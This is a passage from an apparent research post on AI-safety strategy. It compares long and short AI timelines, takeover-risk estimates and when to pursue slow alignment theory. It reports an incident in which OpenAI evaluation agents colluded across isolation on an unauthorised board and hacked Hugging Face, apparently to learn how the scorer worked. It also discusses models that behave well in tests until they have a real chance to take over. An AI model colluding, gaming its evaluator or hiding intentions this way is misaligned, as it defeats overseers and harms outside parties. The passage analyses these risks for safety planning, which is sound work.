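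A change of technology would also remove much of the extra time that long timelines give ordinary research. If a new kind of AI appears in 2040 and becomes dangerous in 2045, people will have had only five years to test and fix it, even if they have worked on alignment for decades. Theory that applies to any capable agent would lose less of that time, which is one of the better reasons to expect that a moonshot will be needed if dangerous AI arrives late.

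Takeoff could also be faster if AI arrives late, because chips will have piled up by then, as Kokotajlo argued in 2020. Commenters on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* disputed how dangerous this would be. In that scenario, published in July, the US and China agree to hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They deliberately slow the search for better algorithms but keep building data centres. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) cites figures from the scenario in which the world's stock of AI chips grows about 200-fold between the 2029 deal and 2034.

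One commenter thought researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so a small laboratory was unlikely to find such an algorithm. A third argued that even a brilliant algorithm would be limited by the size of the model it ran on, but withdrew the point after noticing how many chips the scenario's world would have. With so much hardware available, an algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect than it would today. A fourth preferred to slow research on algorithms by restricting the supply of chips, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years.

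Why AI arrives late therefore matters more than when it arrives. If AI is late because every improvement is hard to make, takeoff will probably be slow. If it is late because developers lacked one important idea while they kept buying chips, takeoff could be very fast once somebody has the idea. A fast takeoff leaves little time for trial and error, so ordinary research is more likely to fail. But it also leaves companies little time to adopt an unfamiliar theory, unless the theory is ready and people already know how to use it.

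The kind of delay also affects which research gets done. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* prefers a slowdown to a complete halt partly because alignment researchers would have less to work with if AI stopped improving. Theoretical work, such as defining what an agent is, doesn't depend on AI improving, so a halt would hold it back less than ordinary research, which raises F. But *AI 2040* also says that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse into a new race within about a decade, five years before the researcher would finish.

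Companies that race today could also still be racing in 2045, and Forethought thinks China and the US would by then be about equally likely to lead. In a race that close, neither side would have much of a lead to use for safety. Fifteen more years would produce better safety methods, but developers might still not delay a model to use them.

### How much estimates of the risk fall with time

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates how likely a superintelligence built that year would be to cause an existential catastrophe. McAleese thought the probability would be 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on alignment. He took Ord's estimate of 10% for the whole century as a lower limit, because Ord assumed a lot of future safety work. He settled on 50%, which he called very uncertain.

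He then guessed that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. He expected progress to slow as researchers finished the easier work, but he also expected more people to join the field and their experiments to become more relevant as AI got closer to its final form. He assumed that these effects would roughly cancel out, so he drew a straight line that reached almost zero after 50 years. The line puts the risk at 42% in 2030 and 27% in 2045. On these numbers, a moonshot could still reduce the risk substantially in 2045, even after years of ordinary research.

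More recent estimates depend on how people handle takeoff as well as how long it lasts. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of takeover under plans with different amounts of political will behind them. He put the risk at 7% under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% under Plan E, which has almost no dedicated effort.

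Eli Lifland made a similar comparison for *AI 2040*. He estimated how long takeoff would last under each plan and how likely people would be to avoid a misaligned takeover. He measured takeoff from the automated coder to AI capable of taking over. The table gives the chance of a misaligned takeover, which is 100% minus his estimate of the chance of avoiding one.

| Estimate | Conditions | Time available | Chance of takeover |
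|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7% |
| Lifland, July 2026 | Verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% |
| Lifland, July 2026 | US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the time on safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| Lifland, July 2026 | US regulates its own companies | About 1.5 years | 55% |
| Lifland, July 2026 | Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% |
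| Lifland, July 2026 | Companies race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 75% |

The risk falls steadily with time, but time can't explain the whole drop. A leading company that uses up some of its lead gets only about five weeks more than it would in a race, yet the risk is 15 percentage points lower. Lifland must think the company would also use its time better. At the other end of the table, a government that negotiates and enforces an international slowdown takes the danger very seriously, so it would probably do better than a racing company even with the same amount of time.

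His inputs also allow a rough check on how much extra research helps. Hamamoto reports that Lifland assumes 200 researcher-years of safety work in the race and a million in the slowdown. The odds of avoiding takeover are 7.7 times as high in the slowdown. Even if the extra research caused all of that improvement, each doubling of researcher-years would multiply the odds by only about 1.2. Someone who shares these estimates shouldn't expect a larger field to make ordinary research succeed by itself.

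Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the precise figures, though he was confident that the slowdown was substantially better than sabotage, a lead spent on safety, or a race. The disagreement among the five authors who gave numbers is also a reason to treat the figures with caution. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover ranged from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) for a race, but only from 70% to 81% for the slowdown.

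If the world goes slowly on purpose, ordinary efforts would fail about 20 to 30% of the time by these estimates, and Greenblatt's earlier estimate was lower still. These figures already include any theoretical work people do during the slowdown, so ordinary research alone might fail somewhat more often. Under the formula, a moonshot would be worth more than it is to the optimist in the first table and less than it is to the pessimist.

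But the researcher's 2045 could come without a negotiated slowdown, simply because AI takes longer to build than people expect. If companies then race through takeoff as they would have in 2030, Lifland's 75% would be a better starting point. Fifteen extra years of research at McAleese's rate would lower it to 60%. This estimate is crude because it combines two models that weren't designed to be used together, but it shows how the failure rate could remain high even if AI arrives late. All five authors consider the race the most likely path, giving it a 25% to 50% chance, and give the slowdown only 3% to 15%.

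### Whether trial and error is working

Ordinary research relies on trial and error, which is enough only if serious failures appear while people can still recover from them. People also have to notice these failures and fix the causes, not only the symptoms, and the fixes have to keep working on more capable models.

The best news for ordinary research this year is that fixes from Chen and colleagues' AI agents also worked on larger models. People may soon be able to fix problems very quickly once they can measure them. But the agents started with a list of known failures and a score for each.

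A harder test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Kokotajlo discusses the attack in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) as a real-world case of people losing control of AI. According to METR's August investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

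The failure appeared while people could still recover from it, which supports the case for trial and error, but they were slow to notice it. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. A week's delay is harmless if the agents were only trying to understand a test, but it might not be if they were copying themselves onto other computers.

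OpenAI paused training in September because agents had been probing government sites. It isn't clear whether this meant its first round of fixes had failed, since some of the probing happened over the summer. When training resumed, OpenAI cut off the models' internet access, which limits what an agent can do without changing what it tries to do. The precaution is sensible, but OpenAI will have to give it up whenever it wants the model to do useful work online.

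Anthropic had a related problem. Its audits hadn't prepared it for the misalignment its models showed this year. Fixing each problem as it appears will be much harder if developers can't predict which problems the next model will have.

These failures are weaker evidence about 2045 than they might seem. They happened in a year when, according to METR, Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. If AI takes until 2045, developers would have far longer to study each model before they had a more capable one. But OpenAI chose to resume its largest run within weeks, though nobody forced it to. Slow technical progress gives companies more time, but they might not use it for safety.

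More time also doesn't help with a failure that weaker systems don't show. An AI with no chance of taking over has little reason to try, even if it doesn't share its designers' goals. It may behave well in every test for twenty years, then behave differently when it first has a real chance to succeed. Developers can test for this with fake opportunities to take over, but models already recognise some tests, and more capable models will probably recognise more.

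Suppose AI could fail in five ways, any one of which would lead to a takeover. Four of them show up in weaker systems, and researchers working in a hurry fix each of these 90% of the time. The fifth doesn't show up in advance, and people have a 50% chance of avoiding it by luck or good judgement. Their chance of avoiding all five is then 0.9^4 × 0.5, or 33%. With fifteen more years of slow progress, ordinary research might fix each of the four visible failures 99% of the time, but the chance of avoiding all five would still be only 48%, because the extra time doesn't improve the odds of avoiding the fifth.

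So the case for a moonshot depends heavily on whether failures like the fifth exist. The events of 2026 don't settle this, because any failure people have seen is one that current systems can show. They do make it easier to believe that developers will miss things.

### Which beliefs leave room for a moonshot

People who think AI will be aligned by default have little reason to fund a moonshot. People who hold the view that *Different senses of alignment by default* calls "tractable alignment" don't have much more reason. They think AI companies won't succeed by carrying on as usual, but can avoid catastrophe with well-aimed research, plausible policy changes and more concern about safety among their staff. The remedies are more funding, regulation, legal liability and coordination, and fifteen extra years would help with all of them.

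At the other extreme, if alignment is as far beyond today's researchers as Benson-Tilsen suspects, both ordinary research and the moonshot will almost certainly fail. The next table gives illustrative numbers for four beliefs, assuming AI arrives late.

| Belief | Ordinary research fails (F) | Moonshot then delivers and people use it (D) | Chance that the moonshot prevents a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
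| AI will be aligned by default | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Alignment is tractable with concerted effort | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| Ordinary methods break down on AI that could take over, but fifteen years of theory could solve the problem | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Alignment is beyond anyone now working on it | 95% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Pessimism about alignment therefore strengthens the case for a moonshot only up to a point. The third belief supports that case by far the most, but it is quite specific. It holds only if trial and error misses some problems, theory can find them, fifteen years is about the right amount of time, and developers would listen, so an opponent has to deny only one of these claims.

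But the researcher doesn't have to be confident in the third belief. Suppose she gives the four beliefs, from top to bottom, credences of 20%, 40%, 15% and 25%. If AI arrives late, her programme has a 1.5% chance of preventing a takeover, and 60% of that comes from the third belief, which she thinks is probably false. If the chance of late arrival is 40%, the overall chance is 0.6%. That would be a lot for one person's career to achieve, but it is the effect of the whole programme, which needs other people's work too.

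Since most of the value comes from the third belief, she should plan her research around it. If she worked on a theory of how today's models deceive their users, she would be competing with thousands of people running experiments on the same question, who would probably have an answer by 2045. She would do better to study what people can't observe in advance, such as whether an agent that accepts correction while it is weak will still accept it once it can refuse. She should also look for ways to test parts of her theory on weaker systems, because developers in a hurry won't adopt a theory that has never worked in practice.

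The *AI 2040* scenario includes a period for this kind of work. In 2035, AI matches the best human experts, and governments stop it from improving further. Methods that rely on keeping AI under control are starting to reach their limits, and researchers spend the next few years turning alignment into a science. Regulators begin to let AI improve again in 2040, a year before the researcher's programme is due to finish.

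## How good the future is if takeover is avoided early or late

So far, each prevented takeover has counted the same, whenever it would have happened. Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill challenge this in the note Forethought published in January 2026. Preventing a takeover is worth only as much as the future it saves. If the researcher's theory keeps AI under human control in 2045, but a dictator then uses that AI to rule forever, she will have saved much less than she hoped.

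### Two kinds of impact

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish "takeover impact" from "trajectory impact". Takeover impact comes from making AI takeover less likely. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover, because the improvement is lost if AI takes over.

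The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the exact formula. For any one arrival date,

gain = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

P is the chance of avoiding takeover. K is the value of the future if people avoid takeover, on a scale where takeover is 0 and the best achievable future is 1. The letter b marks what happens without the extra work, and x marks what happens with it.

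Suppose some work raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 60% to 61%, and the future would be worth 0.20 if takeover is avoided. The gain is 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.002. If the work instead raised the value of that future from 0.20 to 0.21 and left the chance at 60%, the gain would be 0.006. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to argue for more work on the quality of the future, but concedes that the argument may fail if improving the future by a percentage point is much harder than reducing takeover risk by one.

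### Three dates and four things that must go right

The note compares three dates for fully automated AI research and development. If it comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it, takeoff will be fast, and governments will have done little to prepare. By 2035, today's AI will have had about a decade to spread through the economy. The US will probably still lead, but other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. By 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to lead.

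For each date, Taylor and MacAskill estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. They assumed that almost all of its expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, which requires four things:

- No tiny group seizes power. They drew the line at fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic, kills everyone or permanently damages humanity's prospects.
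- Enough of the people with power have good enough values, meaning values that would lead them to the right goals if they reflected well.
- They do reflect well, and groups with different values can strike deals. This could fail if people fix their values too early, absorb ideas that corrupt them, or use threats.

Each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the value of the future is the product of all four.

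| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
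| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.157, so her published figure is slightly too low. The calculations below use the products of the inputs, except in quotations from the note.

Two trends in the first row work against each other. A slower takeoff makes a coup harder, so Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant America at 22% if AI arrives in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. But she also thinks that the later AI arrives, the more likely China is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning dominance that no rival can challenge. She puts the chance of this at 10%, 30% and 50% for the same three dates, and thinks Chinese dominance would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time.

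The risk of other catastrophes is slightly higher on longer timelines. People would spend longer with AI that can help design a bioweapon but can't yet protect everyone from one, although they would also have longer to build defences. The effect on war is less clear. A very sudden takeoff might put one side decisively ahead before the other considered fighting, while a slow one would leave time for treaties. A later arrival also leaves more years in which a great-power war could start.

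MacAskill's figures are about a quarter of Taylor's, mainly because he is much less confident about people's values. He gives some weight to the idea that only people who already sympathise with broadly utilitarian views would end up with the right goals. This difference mostly cancels when either of them compares two dates, but it matters for comparing takeover impact with trajectory impact.

### What the numbers recommend

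Work on takeover risk should prioritise 2027 over 2035 if, leaving aside how likely each date is,

risk reduction in 2027 ÷ risk reduction in 2035 > value in 2035 ÷ value in 2027

On the published figures, the right-hand side is 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068 ÷ 0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill. To favor 2027 over 2035, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would have to reduce it in 2027 by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures or 1.54 points on MacAskill's. To favor 2045 over 2035, they would need a reduction in 2045 that is 93% larger than in 2035 on Taylor's published figures (75% with her product corrected) or 58% larger on MacAskill's.

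These adjustments are modest. In the first neglectedness model, with even odds and 20% growth, early work was 13 times as valuable as late work. Anyone who accepts a ratio near that will still favor early work after allowing for the future being better if takeover is avoided in 2035. The adjustments matter more to someone who thinks early and late work are nearly equal in value.

Taylor and MacAskill concluded that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on shorter timelines, where they can probably reduce risk enough to break even. They concluded that funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. A slower takeoff might also let funders pay for large numbers of AI researchers, which would all be equally skilled and cost nothing to recruit.

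They tentatively recommended that work on the quality of the future focus on 2045, because takeover seems less likely if AI arrives late. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 50% early and 80% late, the same improvement to the future would be worth 60% more late. They weren't sure that people could improve the future equally in both cases, though. Researchers have only recently studied dangers such as AI-enabled coups in depth, and in another decade or two they might find much better ways to prevent them. But people who care about unusual issues, such as whether AI systems can suffer, would probably have less influence over a government project than they have over today's companies.

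Forethought argued in 2025 that work on neglected questions about the quality of the future looks better if AGI is at least three years away, because new fields take years to produce results. Some of those questions, such as who should own distant space, will arise late in takeoff, when AI could do much of the research. This often makes working on them now much less valuable, but in many cases the work could be well worth doing even if its value fell by 90%.

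### How much depends on guesses

Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their own numbers. They first expected a better future if AI arrived later, because short timelines seemed so chaotic, but later thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They considered the estimates less important than the general point that the value of the future matters as well as the risk of takeover.

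The table supports their caution. If only the first two rows counted, 2035 would be 4% better than 2027 on Taylor's estimates and 6% better on MacAskill's. Most of 2035's advantage comes from the rows on values and on reflection and bargaining. Taylor called her inputs for both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill said he was particularly unsure about reflection and bargaining. The note attributes most of the harm from short timelines to extreme concentration of power, but the row for that adds little to 2035's advantage. The values row does account for milder concentration, with perhaps a hundred people in charge.

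The last two rows also depend on a moral assumption. If a peaceful, prosperous future would already have most of the value of the best one, the timing of AI barely affects the value of preventing takeover, and there is little reason to include these rows. MacAskill thinks such a future could still fall far short of what is possible.

The estimates for other catastrophes may be too optimistic. Taylor's figure falls by only two percentage points in the 18 years between her first and last dates. If each extra year instead carried a 1% risk of a catastrophe that humanity survived but never fully recovered from, 2035's advantage over 2027 would fall from about 31% to 22% on Taylor's numbers, and the future after a 2045 arrival would be worth 0.13. This test leaves out extinction before AI arrives because that risk should lower the probability of late arrival instead, and including it here too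 would count it twice.

### Which futures a researcher would save

The note estimates the average value of a future without takeover, but the futures that someone's work saves may be worse than average. Forethought's 2025 paper illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. One is well run, with a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and a future worth 0.19. The other is badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 0.01. The average future is worth 0.10, but 95% of preventable catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the average future saved is worth only 0.019.

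This could change the comparison between dates. Suppose takeover risk at a late date has the same pattern, but early arrival raises the risk to 60% in the well-run world and 80% in the badly run one. Preventing an early takeover would then save a future worth 0.087 on average, more than four times as much as preventing a late one. The risks for the early date are invented, but they illustrate how early work could save better futures even if the average future is no better.

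The effect may be weaker for moonshot research, which makes a difference when ordinary research has failed. If ordinary research failed because alignment was technically very hard, the well-run world would also be in danger, and saving it would be worth a lot. If it failed because companies were reckless, the future would probably be worse, but those companies would probably ignore the moonshot researcher's theory anyway.

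### The judgement about China

Taylor and MacAskill's low value for 2045 depends heavily on what they expect if China leads. People disagree about how likely a Chinese lead is, whether it would bring lasting dominance, and how bad that would be.

Present evidence supports their view that China is unlikely to lead soon. In October 2026, Forethought described America's real edge as having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a post from June, also argues that China is too far behind in chips to catch up, and that AI's ability to improve itself would probably make the gap permanent. Neither point is much evidence about 2045, since a slow takeoff would give China time to build its own chip industry. One commenter thought most of the strategic gains from AI might come from automating factories, where China's chances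 are better.

A country that leads might also never dominate. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the assumption that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats it as a premise that needs separate analysis. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* emphasizes the size of the gap, arguing that China is unlikely to lose its power if Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI. The same should hold for America if China leads. If both countries were half as likely to gain lasting dominance as Taylor thinks, her first row would be roughly 88%, 90% and 86%, so the figures would differ less between arrival dates.

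*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues that people under a dominant Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would probably live fairly well on average, since rulers with nothing to fear might relax some of their control. But the future would probably still miss most of its possible value, because moral progress depends on open debate. Taiwan's record suggests that this loss would come from the system of government rather than from Chinese culture. The writer also expects a Chinese lead to make takeover more likely. In a reply to *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI?*, Erich Grunewald added that censorship could hide accidents and reckless decisions from the rest of the world.

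Critics have doubts about both Chinese-led and American-led futures. One commenter pointed out that the outlook of China's leaders has changed massively several times in the past century, so their present values may not last. Another leaned very slightly towards a Chinese-led future, despite their family's history with the CCP, but considered both options extremely risky. The June post's writer still prefers an American lead, but thinks it could entrench an oligarchy, and that the CCP's obsession with keeping power gives it a strong motive to stop AI from escaping its control.

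Suppose Chinese dominance were no more likely than American dominance to lead to extreme concentration of power. If nothing else changed, the value of the future on Taylor's numbers would be 0.22 for 2027 and 0.20 for 2045, so 2045 would still come last. But if people's values and their ability to reflect and bargain were also as good in 2045 as she expects in 2035, the figures would be 0.22 for 2027, 0.31 for 2035 and 0.32 for 2045. That would move 2045 from last place to first without changing any estimate of takeover risk. The second assumption is generous to 2045, though, because some of Taylor's worries about late arrival, such as AI changing people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse, have little to do with China.

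### What follows for a moonshot

Of the note's three dates, only 2045 leaves enough time for the researcher's fifteen-year programme, and 2027 is too early even for her two-year project. Her original table used 2030 and 2045, so the next table uses an estimate of the future's value for 2030, taken from a straight line between each author's figures for 2027 and 2035. It then scales her 2045 scores by the future's value for 2045 relative to 2030, treating all her original scores as reductions in takeover risk. Her odds are still 60% for 2030 and 40% for 2045. The last column uses the adjusted figures of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.32.

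| Plan | Original score | With Taylor's values | With MacAskill's values | With Taylor's values, adjusted for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year project | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Fifteen-year programme | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Narrower theory with early tools | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The narrower theory ranks first in every column. The fifteen-year programme falls below the two-year project with either author's values, but nearly matches the narrower theory after the adjustment for China. So a judgement about Chinese politics in the 2040s can affect the case for a mathematical theory of agency about as much as many judgements about the mathematics can.

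An alignment researcher's theory could also affect the quality of the future directly. If it showed how to build AI that leaves people room to change their minds, it might keep designers from fixing humanity's values too early. But a theory that made AI reliably obedient could help a dictator or make hastily chosen goals permanent.

Even small effects of this kind can matter. In the earlier example with four beliefs about alignment, her programme had a 1.5% chance of preventing a takeover if AI arrived late. With a future worth 0.157, that is a gain of about 0.0024. If people would avoid takeover 70% of the time, she could match or cancel that gain by raising or lowering the value of the future by about a third of a percentage point. She should therefore ask early in the programme who could use her theory, and whether it would work equally well for someone trying to seize power.

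## Whether work for long timelines can wait

Until now, the researcher has had to pick one plan and stick to it. She could instead do the two-year monitoring project first, and start the fifteen-year programme in late 2028 if AI hasn't arrived by then. In her two-date example, the detour costs nothing. The programme would end in 2043 instead of 2041, which is still before 2045, so she would get the value of both:

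0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (1 + 6) = 4.6

If she did them in the other order, the monitors would come too late for 2030, and she would score only 0.4 × (6 + 1) = 2.8.

The sequencing argument is that people have to do work for early arrival now or not at all, but can start work for late arrival once AI has failed to arrive early. Delaney calls this advantage of planning for short timelines option value. Someone who planned for short timelines and was wrong has time to make a new plan, unlike someone who made the opposite mistake.

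The researcher's example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it leaves four years between the end of her programme and the arrival of AI. If the later date were 2042 instead of 2045, doing the quick project first would push the programme past its deadline. That order would then score 2.2, compared with 2.4 for doing the programme first.

### Five hundred researchers and two dates

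In 2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gave an example in which sequencing entirely determines the plan. A planner directs 500 researchers, the only people who will ever work on AI safety. AI will arrive in either 2033 or 2043, with even odds, and the planner wants the total effort on each case to match its probability.

The early and later cases receive equal totals only if all 500 researchers spend the first decade on the early case. Each case then gets 5,000 researcher-years. If the researchers were split evenly instead, each case would receive 2,500 researcher-years by 2033. But if AI hadn't arrived by then, all 500 would spend the next decade on the later case, bringing its total to 7,500.

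Matching effort to probability is a sensible goal if each doubling of effort does the same amount of good in both cases. Let p be the probability of the early date, a the number of years until it, and b the number of years until the late one. The share of researchers who should start on the early case is then

p × b ÷ a

or everyone, if this comes to more than 1. With a 20% chance of AI in 10 years and an 80% chance in 20, the share is 40%, twice the probability of the early date. With the same odds and dates 3 and 15 years away, it is 100%.

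The writer acknowledged that the example leaves a lot out. The field will probably grow, which strengthens the case for early work. Money is more flexible than labour, since a funder can spend everything this year but nobody can work next decade's hours in advance. The planner in the example learns in 2033 which case is real, but actual researchers may never get such a clear signal.

The example treats all researcher-years as equivalent, and this is the omission that matters most for slow research. The writer noted that people might regret starting too late on work that needs many calendar years. Forethought similarly warns that not all work for long timelines "can be costlessly deferred to the future". Its examples of work suited to long timelines include building an AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time.

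Nate Soares describes a more extreme case in *A note about differential technological development*. In his toy model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. If AGI is 26 years away, somebody has to start on each of these four within a year. A field of 500 people that spent its first two years only on urgent problems would fail, even with 12,000 researcher-years still to come. It could avoid this by assigning four people to the long pieces at the start.

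### What a delay costs

Suppose a project takes t years and someone postpones it by d years. If AI arrives less than t years from now, the project would have been too late anyway. If AI arrives more than t + d years from now, the project still finishes in time. The delay matters only in between:

cost of delay = value of the finished project × chance that AI arrives between t and t + d years from now

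The next table applies this to a ten-year project postponed by five years. It uses Ord's forecast as the broad one, and his median was still 2038 when Wiblin interviewed him in July. Ord's published figures are 10% within 3 years, 20% within 5, 50% within 12 and 90% within 100. The table interpolates linearly between these figures on a logarithmic scale of time.

The table's short forecast comes from Brendan Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). He put a 60% chance on an automated coder arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, if development went as fast as technically feasible. The chance that it still hasn't arrived therefore halves over those five years, from 40% to 20%. The table assumes that this chance keeps halving every five years, and that the project would otherwise start in January 2027.

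| | Ord, transformative AI | Halstead, automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives within 10 years, so the project is too late anyway | 44% | 85% |
| AI arrives in 10 to 15 years, so the delay is fatal | 10% | 8% |
| AI arrives after 15 years, so the project still finishes | 46% | 8% |
| Share of the project's expected value lost to the delay | 19% | 50% |

On Halstead's forecast, the delay removes half of the project's expected value, compared with about a fifth on Ord's. But the absolute losses are similar, at 8% and 10% of the finished project's value. The relative loss is larger on Halstead's shorter forecast because the project had little chance of finishing in time even without the delay.

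The relative loss depends on how likely AI is to arrive around the time the project would finish, and a forecaster's median is a poor guide to that. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a median of mid-2032 for an automated coder, but a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Interpolated the same way, his forecast implies that the five-year delay would reduce the project's value by 17%, slightly less than on Ord's forecast, although Lifland's median was more than five years earlier. Halstead published no figures beyond 2035, so his column depends heavily on the assumption about later years. If the yearly chance of arrival fell over time, as it does in the other two forecasts, the delay might reduce the project's value by only a quarter.

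Short delays do much less harm. Postponing the ten-year project by one year reduces its value by 6% on Ord's forecast and 13% on Halstead's. A delay is decisive when there is a particular reason to expect AI between the project's original finish date and its delayed one. In the *AI 2040* scenario, for instance, regulators let AI start improving again in 2040. A ten-year project started now would finish more than three years before that, but one started five years from now would finish after it.

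The formula leaves out the value of unfinished work. If Nesov is right that AI systems could continue a half-built theory, delaying a project also does damage when AI arrives before the project would have ended. If AI arrives in eight years, a ten-year project started now would be 80% complete, but one started five years late would be only 30% complete, so people would have much less to hand over to the AI systems.

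### Which project to do first

The cost of delay has to be weighed against what the researcher would do in the meantime. Suppose she has a quick project that takes d years and a slow one that takes t years, with t longer than d, and she means to do both. If AI arrives after t + d years, the order makes no difference, because she finishes both either way. If it arrives earlier, doing the quick one first leaves her with a finished quick project in every case where AI takes more than d years. Doing the slow one first leaves her with a finished slow project only if AI takes more than t years. She should therefore start with the slow project only if

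good done by slow project ÷ good done by quick project > P(d to t + d) ÷ P(t to t + d)

where P is the chance that AI arrives within that range of years.

For a five-year and a ten-year project, the right-hand side is about 3 on either forecast in the table. For her own two-year and fifteen-year projects, it is about 22 on Ord's forecast. Her programme should therefore come first only if it would do more than twenty times as much good as the monitors, and nothing in her table suggests a difference close to that. Even someone with broad timelines should usually do a good short project before starting a very long one.

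But the same calculation will probably give the same answer in late 2028, when she has another two-year project in mind. If AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within the next three years is 27% now, and will still be 27% in 2030 if it hasn't arrived by then. A researcher who waits for the early danger to pass before starting her slow work may therefore never start.

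According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI in December 2022 was 2027, about four and a half years away. In January 2026 it was the end of 2030, about five years away. Anyone who shared his views in 2022 and put off slow research until AGI looked more distant would have waited three years for AGI to look about six months further away.

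Postponing the programme again makes sense only if the next quick project is nearly as good as the last one. That could be true for a while, since new models create new problems. But she will presumably do her best quick project first, and other people will do quick projects too. To avoid postponing the programme forever, she could decide now what would make her start it, such as finishing the monitors or failing to find another project at least half as valuable.

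### What waiting preserves and destroys

A researcher who waits should learn more about when AI will arrive, but she may lose the time to act on it. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to January 2035 in January 2026, which cut the time he expected to have from about 39 years to nine. If someone with his forecasts had spent those years waiting to see whether there was time for a ten-year programme, they would have learned that a programme begun in 2021 would probably have finished before AGI, but one begun in 2026 probably would not.

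She would also learn more about what advanced AI looks like, which would help a lot with work that depends on the details of particular systems. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer guessed in 2022 that if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, only between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of the time would still be useful. Someone preparing for 2045 therefore has good reason to leave such research until later. A theory of agency is meant to apply to any capable system, so if it does, she would gain less by waiting to see which kind people build.

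Better tools are the strongest reason to wait. If AI could reduce her programme from fifteen years to ten, she could postpone it by five years and still finish on the original date. Suppose twelve of the fifteen years are serial and the other three are work that others could share. AI that did all the shareable work almost instantly would make up for a three-year delay, but to make up for a longer one it would have to shorten the serial steps too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how quickly technological advances might raise the limit on useful parallel work. If they raise it quickly, some of her twelve serial years could become work that many AI systems do side by side.

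But she can start now and still benefit from these tools. If good AI assistants appear in 2030, she can use them for all the work she has left. The only drawback of starting early is the extra effort of doing the first few years of work by hand, and by 2030 she will know better what to ask for.

Waiting can also destroy knowledge that is hard to rebuild. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* concerns research that seems to require someone to "retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years". Its examples, taken from Soares, are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Much of the progress in such work may exist only in one person's head. If she stops halfway to spend two years on monitors, she may forget why she rejected certain definitions, and a successor who has only her notes may never know. Delaying the start of a slow programme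 is therefore safer than interrupting it.

A whole subject can lapse in the same way. About eight people work at agent-foundations organisations. If a fifth of those remaining left each year for more urgent work and nobody replaced them, fewer than three would be left after five years. Students who might have joined would have chosen other subjects, and anyone who wanted to revive agent foundations in 2031 would have few people to learn it from.

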